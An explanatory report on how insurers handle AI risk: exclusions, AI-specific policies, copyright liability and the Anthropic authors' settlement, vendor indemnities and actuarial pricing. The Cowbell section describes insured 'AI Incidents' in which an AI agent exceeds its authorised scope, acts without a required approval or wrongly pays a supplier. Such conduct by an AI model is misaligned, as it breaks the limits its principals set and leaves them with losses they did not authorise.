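More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to CSIS, which names Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG among those active. In the most detailed count, Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace for contractors, found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions up to 31 July 2026, in the District of Columbia and every state except Minnesota (Rosanes, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*). Monthly filings peaked at 413 in February.

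Of those records, 2,369 were already in force, meaning insurers could use the forms. Bloomberg Law gives the same number as exclusions "filed" for CGL policies, but Rosanes's account also includes umbrella, package and E&O policies. An insurer that files one form in 40 states presumably creates 40 records, so the number of insurers is far smaller. But the review leaves out surplus lines insurers, some of which adopted AI exclusions early.

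The Information's approval figure of more than 80 percent dates from 23 April 2026 and concerns subsidiaries of large insurers. Approval allows an insurer to use an exclusion but doesn't mean it will. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion.

The evidence on policies actually sold is thin and contradictory. Lam, who helped write the ISO forms, told Carrier Management in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Bloomberg Law describes a "limited rollout" so far. Jeziorski (2026) says in *Protecting Your Organization from AI Insurance Exclusions* that insurers are rapidly adding sweeping exclusions to cyber, E&O and general liability renewals. Before the forms took effect, a co-founder of Testudo predicted that 95 percent of insurers would use them immediately, but Testudo sells cover for the losses the forms exclude. A limited rollout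 seems better supported for now. Many commercial policies renew on 1 January, so the 2027 renewals should provide better evidence.

Counting AI exclusions can overstate the loss of cover, because some apply only to personal and advertising injury. It can also understate the loss, because some insurers, according to CSIS, still cover AI losses under cyber or E&O policies but cap the payout at a small fraction of the policy limit. For example, a policy with a $1 million limit might pay at most $100,000 for AI losses.

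### The Geneva Association's table

The Geneva Association's report also includes a table, adapted from work by Aon, that sets 14 kinds of AI loss against eight lines of business insurance. CSIS counts 112 cells, of which 13 read "available", 9 "limited" and 90 "excluded". The main cases in which CSIS says a business can find cover are these:

| AI loss | Where cover is available |
|---|---|
| Bodily injury and damage to physical property from AI defects | Product liability and CGL |
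| Privacy and security breaches | Standalone cyber |
| Discrimination by AI hiring tools | Employment practices liability |
| Patent infringement | Specialist intellectual property policies only |
| Loss of financial assets | A separate crime policy |

CSIS calls the table "the visualization of the retreat". The stronger evidence of a retreat is that some of the losses are not covered by any line. The number of excluded cells is weak evidence, because businesses buy separate lines to cover different losses. A cyber policy, for example, is not expected to cover bodily injury. Even if one line fully covered each of the 14 losses and the other seven excluded it, 98 of the 112 cells would still read "excluded". The table also predates the ISO forms taking effect. One of those forms, CG 40 47, removes generative AI from the CGL cover shown in the table's first row.

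### Withdrawal or a passing gap

CSIS argues that insurers are "regulating by withdrawal". It says insurers of earlier technologies eventually offered cover to customers who met safety conditions, whereas most AI insurers are only securing the right to refuse it. The law professors Abraham and Sharkey (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*. They consider fears about insuring AI liability exaggerated or unwarranted, because silent insurance already covers much of that liability and insurers will develop products that cover AI expressly. They compare AI cover with cyber insurance, which also began small and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States.

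They also want courts to consider AI liability in separate categories, so that difficulty insuring one kind of harm does not affect the rest. ISO's forms partly fit this approach, since an insurer worried about defamation can use CG 40 48 and still cover injuries. Competition may limit exclusions too. McMullin points out that broad exclusions make a policy less attractive, and that some insurers may charge extra for AI instead. Lam argues that without exclusions, an underwriter might refuse to insure a customer at all, and the customer would then lose cover for ordinary accidents as well.

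Abraham and Sharkey rely on silent coverage, but each policy renewed with an AI exclusion removes some of it. A version of their essay is dated 4 November 2025, two months before the ISO forms took effect. New products may not arrive in time to replace the lost cover. When ISO addressed cyber risk in CGL, businesses could already buy separate cyber policies, but Trades Coverage found no standalone product from state-regulated insurers that would restore what contractors lose to the AI exclusions.

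CSIS is right that a blanket exclusion sets no safety standard, since it applies equally to a shop that checks every chatbot guide and one that checks none. But an uninsured shop still has a reason to be careful, because it would have to pay the whole $310,000 itself. That incentive is weaker if the shop has only $50,000 to lose, and the flooded customer would then recover little of what it owes him.

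## Insurance sold specifically for AI failures

A business that loses cover to an AI exclusion can try to buy it back. Products that specifically cover AI failures differ mainly in what triggers a payout. Munich Re's aiSure usually pays when a model makes more errors than agreed. Policies from Armilla, Testudo and AIUC pay mainly when someone brings a claim against the policyholder. Other insurers have added AI wording to existing policies. From January 2027, Cowbell will offer small firms a policy that pays after a defined "AI Incident".

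If the kitchen appliance shop's chatbot gave a customer one wrong installation guide, the mistake could flood a flat. Performance cover might pay nothing, because the chatbot could still be well within its agreed error rate, but a liability policy could pay the whole claim above the retention.

### When a model misses its target

Munich Re issued its first AI policy in 2018, for a model that detected fraud. Munich Re and the buyer agree on how to measure the model's performance and what level it must reach, and Munich Re pays if the model falls short. According to Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the cover has no legal liability element, so nobody has to sue or prove carelessness.

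Suppose a bank uses a model to check a million payments a year for fraud. The policy sets an agreed error rate of 2 percent, values each error above that rate at $50, and has a $100,000 retention. The model is wrong 3 percent of the time. These figures do not come from a real policy.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Errors at the agreed rate | 1,000,000 × 2% | 20,000 |
| Actual errors | 1,000,000 × 3% | 30,000 |
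| Excess errors | 30,000 − 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Loss from excess errors | 10,000 × $50 | $500,000 |
| Payment after the retention | $500,000 − $100,000 | $400,000 |

The bank still bears most of the cost. If each error costs the bank $50, the 30,000 errors cost $1.5 million, and the insurer pays a little over a quarter of that.

To collect, the bank has to show how many decisions were wrong. That is fairly easy for a model that detects fraud, because customers usually complain about fraudulent payments it missed. It would be harder for a model that approves loans, since a lender rarely learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid.

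The number of decisions matters too. With a million payments, chance alone would rarely move the total by more than a few hundred errors, so 10,000 extra errors mean something has changed. With 1,000 payments, a model whose true error rate was still 2 percent would make 30 or more errors by chance in about one year out of 50, and the insurer would have to pay for them.

A model can also get worse even if nobody changes it. Slides from the Casualty Actuarial Society (2023) distinguish two causes. In covariate shift, the inputs change, for example because the bank's customers start making more payments abroad. In concept drift, the same inputs come to mean something different, as when fraudsters learn to imitate ordinary purchases. Munich Re estimates the chance of underperformance from the model's past results, which are little help in predicting drift that hasn't started. This is presumably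 why it also examines the training data and how the buyer monitors and updates the model.

A company that sells an AI model can promise its customers a certain accuracy and buy insurance against having to pay on that promise. Customers could then receive more than a year's fees in compensation, which standard AI contracts mostly don't offer. A company can also insure a model that it uses itself, such as one that inspects finished cars.

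A policy can also pay out for individual errors instead of an error rate. In Munich Re's fraud example, a vendor guarantees to catch every fraudulent transaction, and each one it misses triggers a payout. Munich Re's *Insure the performance of your Artificial Intelligence solutions* gives another example, in which a bank replaces its property valuers with a model and the insurer pays if the model makes a mistake that a human valuer would not have made. Such a mistake seems much harder to prove than a missed fraud, because valuers disagree and somebody would have to decide what a competent one would have said.

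In the Hindustan Times article of October 2026, a Munich Re spokesman gave the limit as up to $50 million. The specialist insurer Mosaic sells a version for AI vendors, which started with a limit of up to 15 million euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars, according to Mixides (2026), in *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers*. In the bank example, the model would have to get about 32 percent of payments wrong to exhaust even the $15 million limit. Munich Re describes the cover as suited to frequent, small losses, so a rare and very large loss needs a different policy.

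### When someone else makes a claim

Armilla and Testudo are Lloyd's coverholders, meaning insurers in the Lloyd's market authorise them to underwrite and sell policies on the insurers' behalf. Those insurers carry the losses, so neither company can offer a higher limit than its insurers will support.

Armilla launched its policy in April 2025. According to Armilla, the policy originally covered damages caused by an AI system's failure to perform as intended, including "hallucinations" (plausible but false output). The version Armilla (2026) announced in January covers financial loss from model errors, defamation, wrong decisions by AI agents, leaks of private data without a hack, and damage to other people's property. It also covers the cost of defending investigations under AI laws, and fines where the law allows.

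Armilla calls this "all risks" cover, which normally means that the policy covers everything it does not exclude. A buyer would therefore learn most from the exclusions, but the announcement gives only examples of what is covered.

Testudo's policy is narrower. According to Atrium, one of the insurers behind it, it covers third-party claims over what generative AI produces, as well as legal costs. It is claims-made and aimed at medium-sized and large companies that use generative AI. Atrium presents it as a remedy for exclusions such as Verisk's, so a furniture chain whose CGL insurer had attached CG 40 47 could use it if its chatbot defamed a competitor.

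To buy insurance through AIUC, a company must have its AI system audited against AIUC's own standard, AIUC-1. The system has to pass, and the result affects the price. Such a policy could cover, for example, losses from a sales agent that exposes customers' personal information or a finance assistant that misquotes tax rules (Fortune, 2025). ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, was the first company with a policy tied to the standard. ElevenLabs says its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, but it did not name the insurers or the policy's limit.

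| | Armilla | Testudo | AIUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| What makes it pay | A claim or investigation over an AI failure | A claim over generative AI output | Harm caused by an AI agent |
| What the insurer relies on | Evaluations and certification of the system | Litigation data and risk scoring | An audit against AIUC-1 |
| Highest published limit per policyholder | $25 million | $9.25 million | $50 million |

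The figure for AIUC's limit comes from CSIS, and the other two come from the insurers' side. Each is a maximum, and a typical policy may be much smaller. Armilla's $25 million is also an aggregate limit, which caps the total paid for all claims in a policy period. If a chatbot gave the same wrong answer to 10,000 customers and each lost $5,000, the damages would be $50 million, twice Armilla's limit.

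Munich Re also sells versions of aiSure that cover lawsuits. One covers claims that an AI system discriminated against a protected group, for instance when screening job applications.

If a buyer has both a liability policy for AI and a cyber policy, each insurer may argue that the other should pay. Chaucer and Armilla (2026) tried to settle this in advance with a package called Vanguard AI. Chaucer, a Lloyd's insurer, covers breaches, ransomware and failures of technology services. Armilla's policy covers erroneous output and actions by AI agents where no cyber event has occurred. If an incident involves both, the insurers follow agreed rules to divide the claim according to the harm. For example, if a hacker shut down a retailer's website for a day and its chatbot then quoted customers false prices, Chaucer would presumably pay for the shutdown and Armilla for the customers' claims.

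### AI wording in existing policies

Some insurers prefer to amend their existing policies. In June 2026 CFC (2026), a specialist insurer, announced explicit AI language for seven policies. They include technology errors and omissions, professional liability, management liability and media cover, and the new wording addresses hallucinations, AI-generated content and model drift, according to Coverager's *CFC adds affirmative AI coverage across insurance portfolio*. The media version took effect on 30 July. A publisher whose AI tool wrote a libellous article could cite wording that mentions AI instead of arguing that an older clause covered it implicitly.

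AXA XL took a narrower approach in October 2024, with an endorsement to its cyber policy. It covers data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from), infringement of usage rights and breaches of the EU's AI Act. But it applies only to companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, as CSIS points out, so a company that only uses ChatGPT isn't covered.

In 2024, the cyber insurer Coalition added an endorsement on attacks that use AI to its American and Canadian cyber policies. The endorsement extends the policy's definition of a security failure to include one caused by AI, and its cover for fraudulent transfers to include instructions sent by deepfake. A company defrauded by deepfake, as Arup was, would have more use for Coalition's wording than for AXA XL's.

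Insurers disagree about whether AI needs a policy of its own. CFC regards AI as an accelerant of risks it already insures, and Chubb's *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI* argues that a payroll fraud carried out with a cloned voice is still a crime loss. But Piers Tuggey, Chaucer's head of cyber, worries that AI exposure "starts to distort coverage lines it was never priced for".

Chubb's argument is convincing for fraud but weaker for an agent that makes a costly mistake when no criminal or breach is involved, since that loss may not fall under any existing line of insurance. AI coverage within a cyber policy also usually shares that policy's limit, so a large AI claim in March could leave little for a ransomware attack in October. Vanguard AI has separate limits of $25 million or more for AI and $10 million for cyber.

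### Cowbell's policy for small firms

The kitchen appliance shop is probably too small for Testudo, and it may not want to pay for an audit. Cowbell, which sells cyber insurance to small and medium-sized American businesses, has designed a policy for firms about the shop's size. The policy goes on sale on 1 January 2027.

The policy pays after an "AI Incident". According to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026), this can mean that an AI tool exceeds its authorised scope, acts without a required approval, exposes data, produces inaccurate or unsafe output, or fails to operate within established controls. Manipulation by an outsider, model drift and algorithmic discrimination can also count.

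The policy can pay for both the firm's own losses and claims by others after a single incident. The firm's own losses include the cost of investigating, correcting false output and notifying the people who received it, as well as money that an agent wrongly paid out and bills that it ran up by repeating a task in a loop. The policy also covers "LLMjacking", in which a thief uses the firm's stolen credentials to run AI models at its expense. Its liability cover can include injury or property damage that results from relying on AI output, which matches the case of the flooded flat almost exactly.

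Bacudo (2026), in *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*, describes a scenario in which an AI agent misreads approvals and pays a supplier twice, and the supplier then goes into liquidation. If, for example, the duplicate payment was $80,000 and the firm recovered $30,000 from the liquidator, the transaction loss would be $50,000 before any retention. A crime policy might not pay for this loss because nobody committed a crime.

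Much of the trigger depends on the rules the firm had already set for its agent. An agent cannot exceed an authorised scope that nobody defined, and a firm with no approval rule cannot easily show that the agent ignored one. A firm without these rules might therefore have to rely on the broader wording about inaccurate output. When it underwrites, Cowbell rates applicants on how they monitor their AI tools, how much authority the tools have and what controls govern them.

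Cowbell will sell the policy through wholesale brokers on a non-admitted basis, which puts it in the surplus lines market. If the insurer became insolvent, the state funds that normally pay a failed insurer's claims would generally not pay claims on this policy. Cowbell's announcement doesn't give the policy's limit. Cowbell says its existing cyber policy for larger companies, Prime One, also covers AI incidents and has a limit of up to $10 million.

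### Where the cover can fail

A policy that explicitly covers AI can still exclude the AI a company uses. Bloomberg Law warns that some policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model, used for its declared purpose. Suppose a deployer lists its vendor's model in January and the vendor replaces that model in June. The insurer could argue that it never agreed to cover the new version, even if the deployer changed nothing itself. The same problem can arise when a company declares a customer service chatbot that answers questions and later lets it issue refunds.

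A buyer could ask for a policy that covers later versions of the model, but an insurer that priced the policy on tests of the old version has reason to resist, because it knows little about how the new one behaves. An aiSure threshold has the same weakness, since Munich Re bases its estimate on the model's past performance.

A policy's definition of AI can also lead to coverage disputes. Bloomberg Law quotes one policy form that refers to systems using "human-defined objectives" and another that refers to systems with "varying levels of autonomy" that may adapt after deployment. An agent that sets its own intermediate goals fits the second definition better than the first. Under the first, an insurer might argue that no human had defined the harmful goal, although the policyholder could answer that a human had set the original task. Munich Re avoids most of this problem by defining AI as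 any statistical machine learning method based on data.

Some policies exclude "black-box" systems, whose behaviour the policyholder cannot explain. Read literally, this exclusion could remove most of the cover for generative AI. Bloomberg Law notes that Anthropic concedes that developers "cannot fully control any given output or behavior". A shop whose installation chatbot runs on Anthropic's model is unlikely to be able to explain the model's behaviour better than Anthropic can. The exclusion makes more sense for a credit-scoring tool, where the buyer can choose a simpler model whose decisions can be explained.

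AXA XL's endorsement illustrates the difficulty of underwriting companies that use third-party models. A company that built its own model can answer an insurer's questions about training data and testing, but a company that rents one usually cannot, and the vendor has no duty to provide the answers. Most deployers rent their models, so the businesses that most need cover are often the hardest to underwrite. AIUC and Armilla partly get around this by testing the finished system from outside.

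Even when a policy covers a model, there is still the question of which losses count as "caused by AI". Armilla's *Your AI product passed technical due diligence* advises buyers to ask whether the policy defines this or lets the insurer decide after a claim. The advice is self-interested, but it applies equally to Armilla's own policy. If an employee copies a chatbot's false figure into a report without checking it, both the chatbot and the employee contributed to the loss, and a policy for AI failures may or may not cover it.

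### Demand and sales

Armilla reports that 90 percent of the 600 buyers in the Geneva Association's survey signalled a need for dedicated generative AI cover. Respondents were not committing to buy, however, and those who want cover in principle may change their minds when they see the price, the limit and the exclusions. The many firms that believed they were already covered might not pay for a second policy until an insurer refused a claim or attached an exclusion.

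Customers' contract requirements may create stronger demand. Armilla reports that Fortune 1000 companies are starting to require AI insurance from their suppliers. A software company that would lose a $2 million contract without a policy has good reason to buy one, even if it thinks a claim is unlikely. However, Armilla sells this insurance and doesn't say how many contracts require it.

There is little evidence of sales. ElevenLabs is a named policyholder, and Munich Re claims "numerous" AI vendors as customers, but the insurers' announcements don't disclose any premium income or paid claims. Cowbell's examples are hypothetical. George Lewin-Smith, Testudo's chief executive, told S&P Global that traditional underwriters were already paying claims while "silently covering a risk that they don't really understand". If he is right, insurers are paying for AI failures under policies that don't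 mention AI.

A paid claim would show how an insurer interprets its own policy wording when money is at stake. Until one is paid, coverage limits are the strongest evidence of how much insurers are willing to risk, and those limits are still small for a large company.

### China's state-led route

China's government has told its insurers to expand supply. On 2 March 2026 four agencies, including the science ministry and the financial regulator, issued 20 guidelines on "sci-tech insurance". CSIS reports that the guidelines make AI a priority for specialised products, alongside fields such as quantum technology and nuclear fusion. They also call for a national system of risk reserves, which will be piloted in Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei, the Yangtze River Delta and the Greater Bay Area around Hong Kong.

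The state-controlled People's Insurance Company of China (PICC), the country's largest property and casualty insurer, had already begun selling a standalone policy for generative AI. It covers claims that AI-generated content infringed intellectual property, misused someone's image or damaged a reputation. It is closer to Testudo's product than to aiSure because another person's claim over the content triggers the coverage.

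Premiums for technology insurance in China reportedly grew by about 44 percent in 2025, compared with about 7.4 percent for the whole industry. CSIS uses these figures to contrast Chinese expansion with American retreat, but the 44 percent covers every kind of technology, with no separate figure for AI, and the growth came before the guidelines. PICC's policy shows that a government can get AI insurance onto the market, though a state-controlled insurer may sell cover at a price that a private one would consider too low. Judging whether the premiums will cover the claims would require PICC's results on this product.

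## Insuring copyright and other intellectual property claims

PICC's policy covers infringement in a model's output. Developers also face claims over the works they copied to train the model. These are much harder to insure because a developer may have copied millions of works before it had a product to sell, whereas a user typically publishes one infringing picture or passage at a time.

Suppose a furniture chain uses an image model to make a picture of a sofa by a window and prints it in its catalogue. A photographer thinks the picture is a near copy of one of her photographs and sues the chain for $30,000. She also sues the model's developer for copying her photograph into its training data. A policy that covers the claim against the chain may not cover the claim against the developer.

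### Cover under each type of policy

The table shows the usual coverage under a policy with no AI exclusion. Wording varies considerably, especially in media and E&O policies, which have no dominant standard form.

| Policy | Developer sued for copying works | User sued over an infringing output |
|---|---|---|
| CGL | Almost never covered, because cover applies only to infringement in the policyholder's advertisements | Covered if the output appeared in an advertisement |
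| Media liability | Doubtful, because the policy is mainly for publishing and training publishes nothing | Covered for most published content |
| Technology E&O | Depends on the form; many cover copyright infringement by the policyholder's software | Covered mainly if the user sells technology, such as software with AI-written code |
| Specialist intellectual property | Possible if the insurer accepts the training data | Covered for the products and rights the policy lists |

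The furniture chain has a good claim on its CGL policy because a catalogue is an advertisement. If it had printed the same picture in an assembly manual, the insurer could refuse to pay. The standard form also excludes advertising and publishing companies from this cover, so a magazine needs a media policy. Adding endorsement CG 40 47 or CG 40 48 to the chain's policy would remove its cover too.

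The developer has weaker arguments for coverage. Some media policies cover gathering material as well as publishing it, and a developer could argue that it gathered the photograph. The insurer would reply that the clause was meant to cover journalists' research. Technology errors and omissions (E&O) insurance looks more promising, but a policy that covers infringement by the policyholder's software may apply only to what the software produces, not to copies made for training.

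Before quoting a price, an underwriter of specialist intellectual property cover examines the product and the rights it might infringe. For an AI model, that means asking where the training data came from. If a developer admitted to using pirated books, the insurer would probably exclude claims over those books from the policy, while a developer that hid their use could lose the whole policy when the insurer found out.

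### Patents, knowing infringement and earlier acts

Most non-specialist policies exclude patent claims, which are expensive to defend. A company can infringe a patent without having seen it. If an AI coding tool writes a program that uses a patented method, the company that runs the program may owe damages even though nobody copied anything.

Insurers also exclude infringement that the policyholder knew about. This exclusion would probably apply to the furniture chain if its designer had typed in the photographer's name and asked for a copy. It is harder to apply to a developer, which copies works deliberately but could say it did not know that this was infringement. Anthropic argues in its registration statement that the application of copyright law to model training "has not been authoritatively resolved", in a passage quoted in ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld's *Anthropic's IPO S1 defends fair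 use in acquiring & using training data* (2026). A developer's claim that it did not know it was infringing seems weaker for books from a pirate site.

Many professional and media policies apply this exclusion only after a final judgment. Until then, the insurer usually has to keep funding the defence, and a settlement ends the case without a judgment. The wording therefore gives a policyholder with a weak case another reason to settle.

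A claim can also fail because of timing. CGL policies exclude material that the policyholder first published before the policy began, and claims-made policies usually exclude acts before a "retroactive date". A developer may be sued years after assembling its training data. If it bought its first E&O policy in 2023 with a retroactive date that year, the policy would not cover claims over books it downloaded in 2021.

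Older intellectual property exclusions also appear in policies that have little to do with publishing, such as D&O. Bloomberg Law suggests that policyholders ask for carve-backs, exceptions that restore some of the excluded cover. For example, if a developer's share price fell after a copyright settlement and its shareholders sued the directors, a D&O insurer might deny cover by arguing that the lawsuit arose from infringement. A carve-back for shareholder claims would prevent the insurer from denying cover on that ground.

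### Anthropic's settlement with authors

*Bartz v. Anthropic*, which three authors filed in August 2024, could have been the largest test of these arguments so far. The authors accused Anthropic of downloading millions of pirated books, as Nolan (2025) reports in *Anthropic reaches $1.5 Billion settlement with authors in landmark copyright case*. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use, an exception that permits some copying without the owner's consent, but that Anthropic had to face trial over the pirated copies it had kept. The two sides settled that August.

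Lieff Cabraser, one of the authors' law firms, announced in *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025) that the settlement covers books from two pirate collections, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. Bricker Graydon's *Anthropic AI* explains that a book needed a standard bookseller's identification number and a registered copyright to qualify, and that only owners of the right to reproduce it could claim. These conditions help explain why the list contains only 482,460 works despite millions of downloads. By April 2026 the authors' side had filed claims for 440,490 of them, or 91.3 percent, according to MLex's *Bartz class reports 91 percent claim rate in US Anthropic settlement* (2026).

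Anthropic agreed to pay at least $1.5 billion plus interest to settle a copyright lawsuit, according to the motion quoted in IPWatchdog's *Anthropic to Pay Largest Publicly Reported Copyright Settlement in History* (2025). The widely reported figure of $3,000 per work was based on 500,000 works, but the final list brings the figure to about $3,109, before lawyers' fees and other costs. A federal judge approved the settlement on 20 July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Approves Anthropic's $1.5B Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit* (2026). The first payments, of about $2,200 per book, were due in the week of 23 November, according to Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026).

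In return, the authors gave up their claims over Anthropic's conduct up to 25 August 2025. Anthropic must also destroy the two pirated libraries. Ropes & Gray's *Anthropic's Landmark Copyright Settlement* (2025) notes that the authors can still sue if Anthropic's models produce text that infringes the copyright in their books.

NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Book Settlement Leaves A Wider Copyright Fight Ahead* reports that some authors and publishers opted out of the settlement and brought their own lawsuits. Music publishers, including the publishing arms of Universal and Sony, are suing over the use of song lyrics and compositions in both training and outputs. Anthropic also faces four copyright actions in Canada. It disputes the allegations in these cases. An insurer considering a new policy for Anthropic would know about all of them and almost certainly exclude them.

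It is uncertain whether insurers paid any of the $1.5 billion. CSIS says Anthropic agreed to pay the sum from its balance sheet. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, ahead of its stock market listing. According to NDTV Profit, the filing shows that the company paid $300 million in 2025 and still owed $1.2 billion on 30 June 2026. NDTV Profit mentions no contribution from insurers, but that doesn't rule one out, because American accounting rules generally require a company to record such a debt in full even if it expects an insurer to reimburse part of it.

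If Anthropic had asked an insurer to contribute to the settlement, the insurer could have argued that the downloads were deliberate or came before the policy's retroactive date. It could also have called the settlement a late licence fee, since many policies exclude royalties that the policyholder should have paid anyway. Anthropic could have answered that no court had found it liable at trial, and that the policy's ambiguities should count against the insurer. The result would depend heavily on the policy's wording.

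Anthropic could afford the $1.5 billion settlement. It had about $132 billion in cash and readily accessible investments at the end of June, according to Muppidi and Hirsch in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*, so the settlement took a little over 1 percent of that. A developer with the same pirated books but only $500 million in the bank would probably have gone bankrupt.

### Why the number of works overwhelms the limit

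American law lets the owner of a registered copyright claim statutory damages without proving what the infringement cost her. A court normally awards between $750 and $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The owner of a novel that earns $10 a year can still claim at least $750 in an ordinary case.

For comparison, the table uses a limit of $300 million, which CSIS gives as the approximate total of OpenAI's reported coverage.

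| Payment per work | Total for 482,460 works | Works that would use up $300 million |
|---|---|---|
| $750 (usual minimum) | $362 million | 400,000 |
| $3,109 (the settlement) | $1.5 billion | about 96,500 |
| $30,000 (maximum unless wilful) | $14.5 billion | 10,000 |
| $150,000 (maximum if wilful) | $72.4 billion | 2,000 |

Even the usual minimum would exhaust the cover. Cover ten times as large, $3 billion, would run out after 100,000 works at $30,000 each. Policies usually treat related claims as a single claim, so the developer would pay only one retention but would also have only one limit for all the works.

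The bottom row may be largely uninsurable, whatever the policy limit. A court must find the infringement wilful to award more than $30,000 per work in statutory damages, and that finding may let the insurer apply its exclusion for knowing infringement. The exclusion may not cover every wilful infringement, because courts can treat reckless disregard of someone's rights as wilful, while an exclusion may require actual knowledge.

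When a developer has copied this many registered works, almost any defeat costs the insurer its full policy limit, so the exact number of works does little to help it price the risk. If the insurer puts the chance of defeat at 10 percent, it has to charge at least $30 million for $300 million of cover, plus legal fees and a return on its capital. It also has very few frontier developers across which to spread the loss.

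The furniture chain's claim is easy to insure by comparison. Unless the infringement was wilful, statutory damages for one photograph are at most $30,000, far below a $1 million policy limit. The chain's legal fees might be higher than the damages.

### When the vendor promises to pay

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have offered business customers an indemnity against some intellectual property claims. The vendor promises to defend the customer in court and to pay the damages or an agreed settlement. If defending the photographer's claim cost $120,000 and the chain lost, a valid indemnity would save the chain $150,000.

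Consumers often get no such promise and may even have to cover the vendor's costs. According to ConductAtlas, the Claude.ai terms make users pay Anthropic's legal costs and damages in disputes arising from, among other things, their use of the service. A freelance designer on a personal plan could therefore have to pay costs that Anthropic would pay for a company on a commercial plan.

Business customers must also meet conditions to be protected. OpenAI's terms have withheld protection from customers who knew or should have known that an output was likely to infringe, and from those who switched off or ignored its filters. Microsoft has required customers to leave its safeguards on and not to try to produce infringing material. These conditions resemble an insurer's exclusion for knowing infringement, but "should have known" is stricter, because a customer can lose protection through carelessness.

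Vendors also commonly exclude claims that result from the customer changing an output or combining it with other material, so even ordinary editing can lead to a dispute. If the chain's designer replaced the pictured sofa with one the chain sells, the vendor might argue that it was no longer responsible for the picture. The designer could reply that the infringement came from the window and the light, which she had not changed.

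The indemnity in Anthropic's commercial terms has excluded claims over trademarks when an output is used in trade, and claims over patented inventions that an output contains. A company that generates a logo is therefore not covered for one of the most likely claims against it. An indemnity also tends to cover only what the customer owes to others. If the chain had to pulp its catalogues and print new ones for $80,000, it would probably pay for that itself.

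Insurers must hold capital against the policies they sell, and regulators check that they do, but vendors don't have to hold any against their indemnities. A vendor with no insurance for these claims can pay its customers only from its own money. A ruling that its model's outputs infringe copyright could bring claims from thousands of customers while copyright owners were also suing the vendor directly.

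Anthropic has enough cash that its ability to pay is only a modest worry for its own customers, but the worry is greater for customers of smaller companies that build products on frontier models. Suppose a start-up with $5 million sells a design tool and indemnifies its 1,000 customers. If 100 of them face claims that cost $150,000 each, the start-up owes $15 million. The model's developer may have agreed to indemnify the start-up, but only if the start-up and its customers have met the developer's conditions. If the start-up goes bankrupt, its customers join its other unsecured creditors.

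A customer with its own insurance is better protected. The furniture chain's CGL insurer could pay the photographer and then try to recover the money from the vendor under the indemnity. If the vendor could not pay, the insurer would bear the loss.

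## Pricing AI risk without a claims history

An insurer that may have to cover a vendor's unpaid indemnity needs to charge for that risk when it sells the policy. Insurers normally set prices based on similar customers' past claims. For AI, they have very few paid claims, so they have to decide how far to trust other evidence.

### From expected loss to premium

An insurer starts with expected frequency (the number of claims per policy each year) and multiplies it by expected severity (the average payment per claim). It adds a charge for uncertainty, then sets the premium high enough to leave room for expenses and profit:

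Premium = (frequency × severity + uncertainty charge) ÷ (1 − share of premium for expenses and profit)

Suppose an insurer offers the kitchen appliance shop separate AI liability cover with a $1 million limit. It expects 0.4 percent of such shops to make a claim each year and expects to pay $100,000 per claim. All figures in this example are invented.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
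| Expected loss | 0.4% × $100,000 | $400 |
| Uncertainty charge | 40% of the expected loss | $160 |
| Premium, with 30% for expenses and profit | ($400 + $160) ÷ 0.7 | $800 |

The uncertainty charge pays for the capital that the insurer holds against bad years and allows for the possibility that its estimates are wrong. A larger pool lowers the cost of that capital per policy, but it doesn't help with wrong estimates, because selling more policies at too low a price increases the loss.

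The shop already pays $8,000 for its ordinary policy. If it has no other insurance, AI cover would raise its insurance costs by 10 percent. In the Geneva Association's survey, over 70 percent of firms with more than 50 employees said they would pay at least 10 percent more to cover generative AI, but fewer than 40 percent of the smallest firms did.

### What 500 policy-years without a claim can show

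Suppose the insurer has covered 250 shops for two years each, a total of 500 policy-years, and has not received a claim. Dividing claims by policy-years gives a frequency of zero, which is no basis for a price.

An actuary can instead calculate the highest claim frequency that is still plausible after a record with no claims. If each policy has a chance *p* of a claim each year, independent of the others, the chance of no claims in 500 policy-years is (1 − *p*)^500. That chance is 5 percent when *p* is about 0.6 percent, so the 95 percent upper bound on the frequency is about 0.6 percent. For any record of *n* policy-years without a claim, the bound is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

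So the record is consistent with any claim frequency from almost zero to 0.6 percent, and with an expected loss of a few dollars to $600 per shop. The insurer would need 3,000 policy-years without a claim to bring the upper bound on frequency down to 0.1 percent. A single claim in the first 500 policy-years would raise the upper bound to about 0.95 percent.

Even these bounds may be too optimistic. A customer can sue years after the harm, so some of the 500 policy-years may still produce claims under an occurrence policy. If all the shops use the same model, their results are not independent, and the insurer learns less from 500 policy-years than the formula implies.

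### Weighing experience against an outside estimate

With so little experience of its own, the insurer will also want an estimate from somewhere else, such as claims against shops whose staff write the installation guides. Actuaries combine the two with a credibility formula:

Estimate = *Z* × own frequency + (1 − *Z*) × outside estimate, where *Z* = *n*/(*n* + *k*)

Here *n* is the number of policy-years, and *k* is the number at which the insurer's own experience gets half the weight. With *n* = 500 and *k* = 1,500, *Z* is 0.25. If the outside estimate is 0.4 percent and the insurer has had no claims, the combined estimate is 0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3 percent, and the expected loss falls from $400 to $300. If the insurer had received four claims, a frequency of 0.8 percent, the combined estimate would be 0.5 percent.

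The hard part is choosing *k*, which depends on how far the outside estimate is likely to be from the truth. In the standard model for rare claims, *k* equals the outside estimate divided by the square of its typical error. A *k* of 1,500 implies a typical error of about 0.16 percentage points. An insurer that thought the error was about 0.4 points would use a *k* of 250, which would make *Z* two-thirds, the combined estimate 0.13 percent, and the expected loss only $133.

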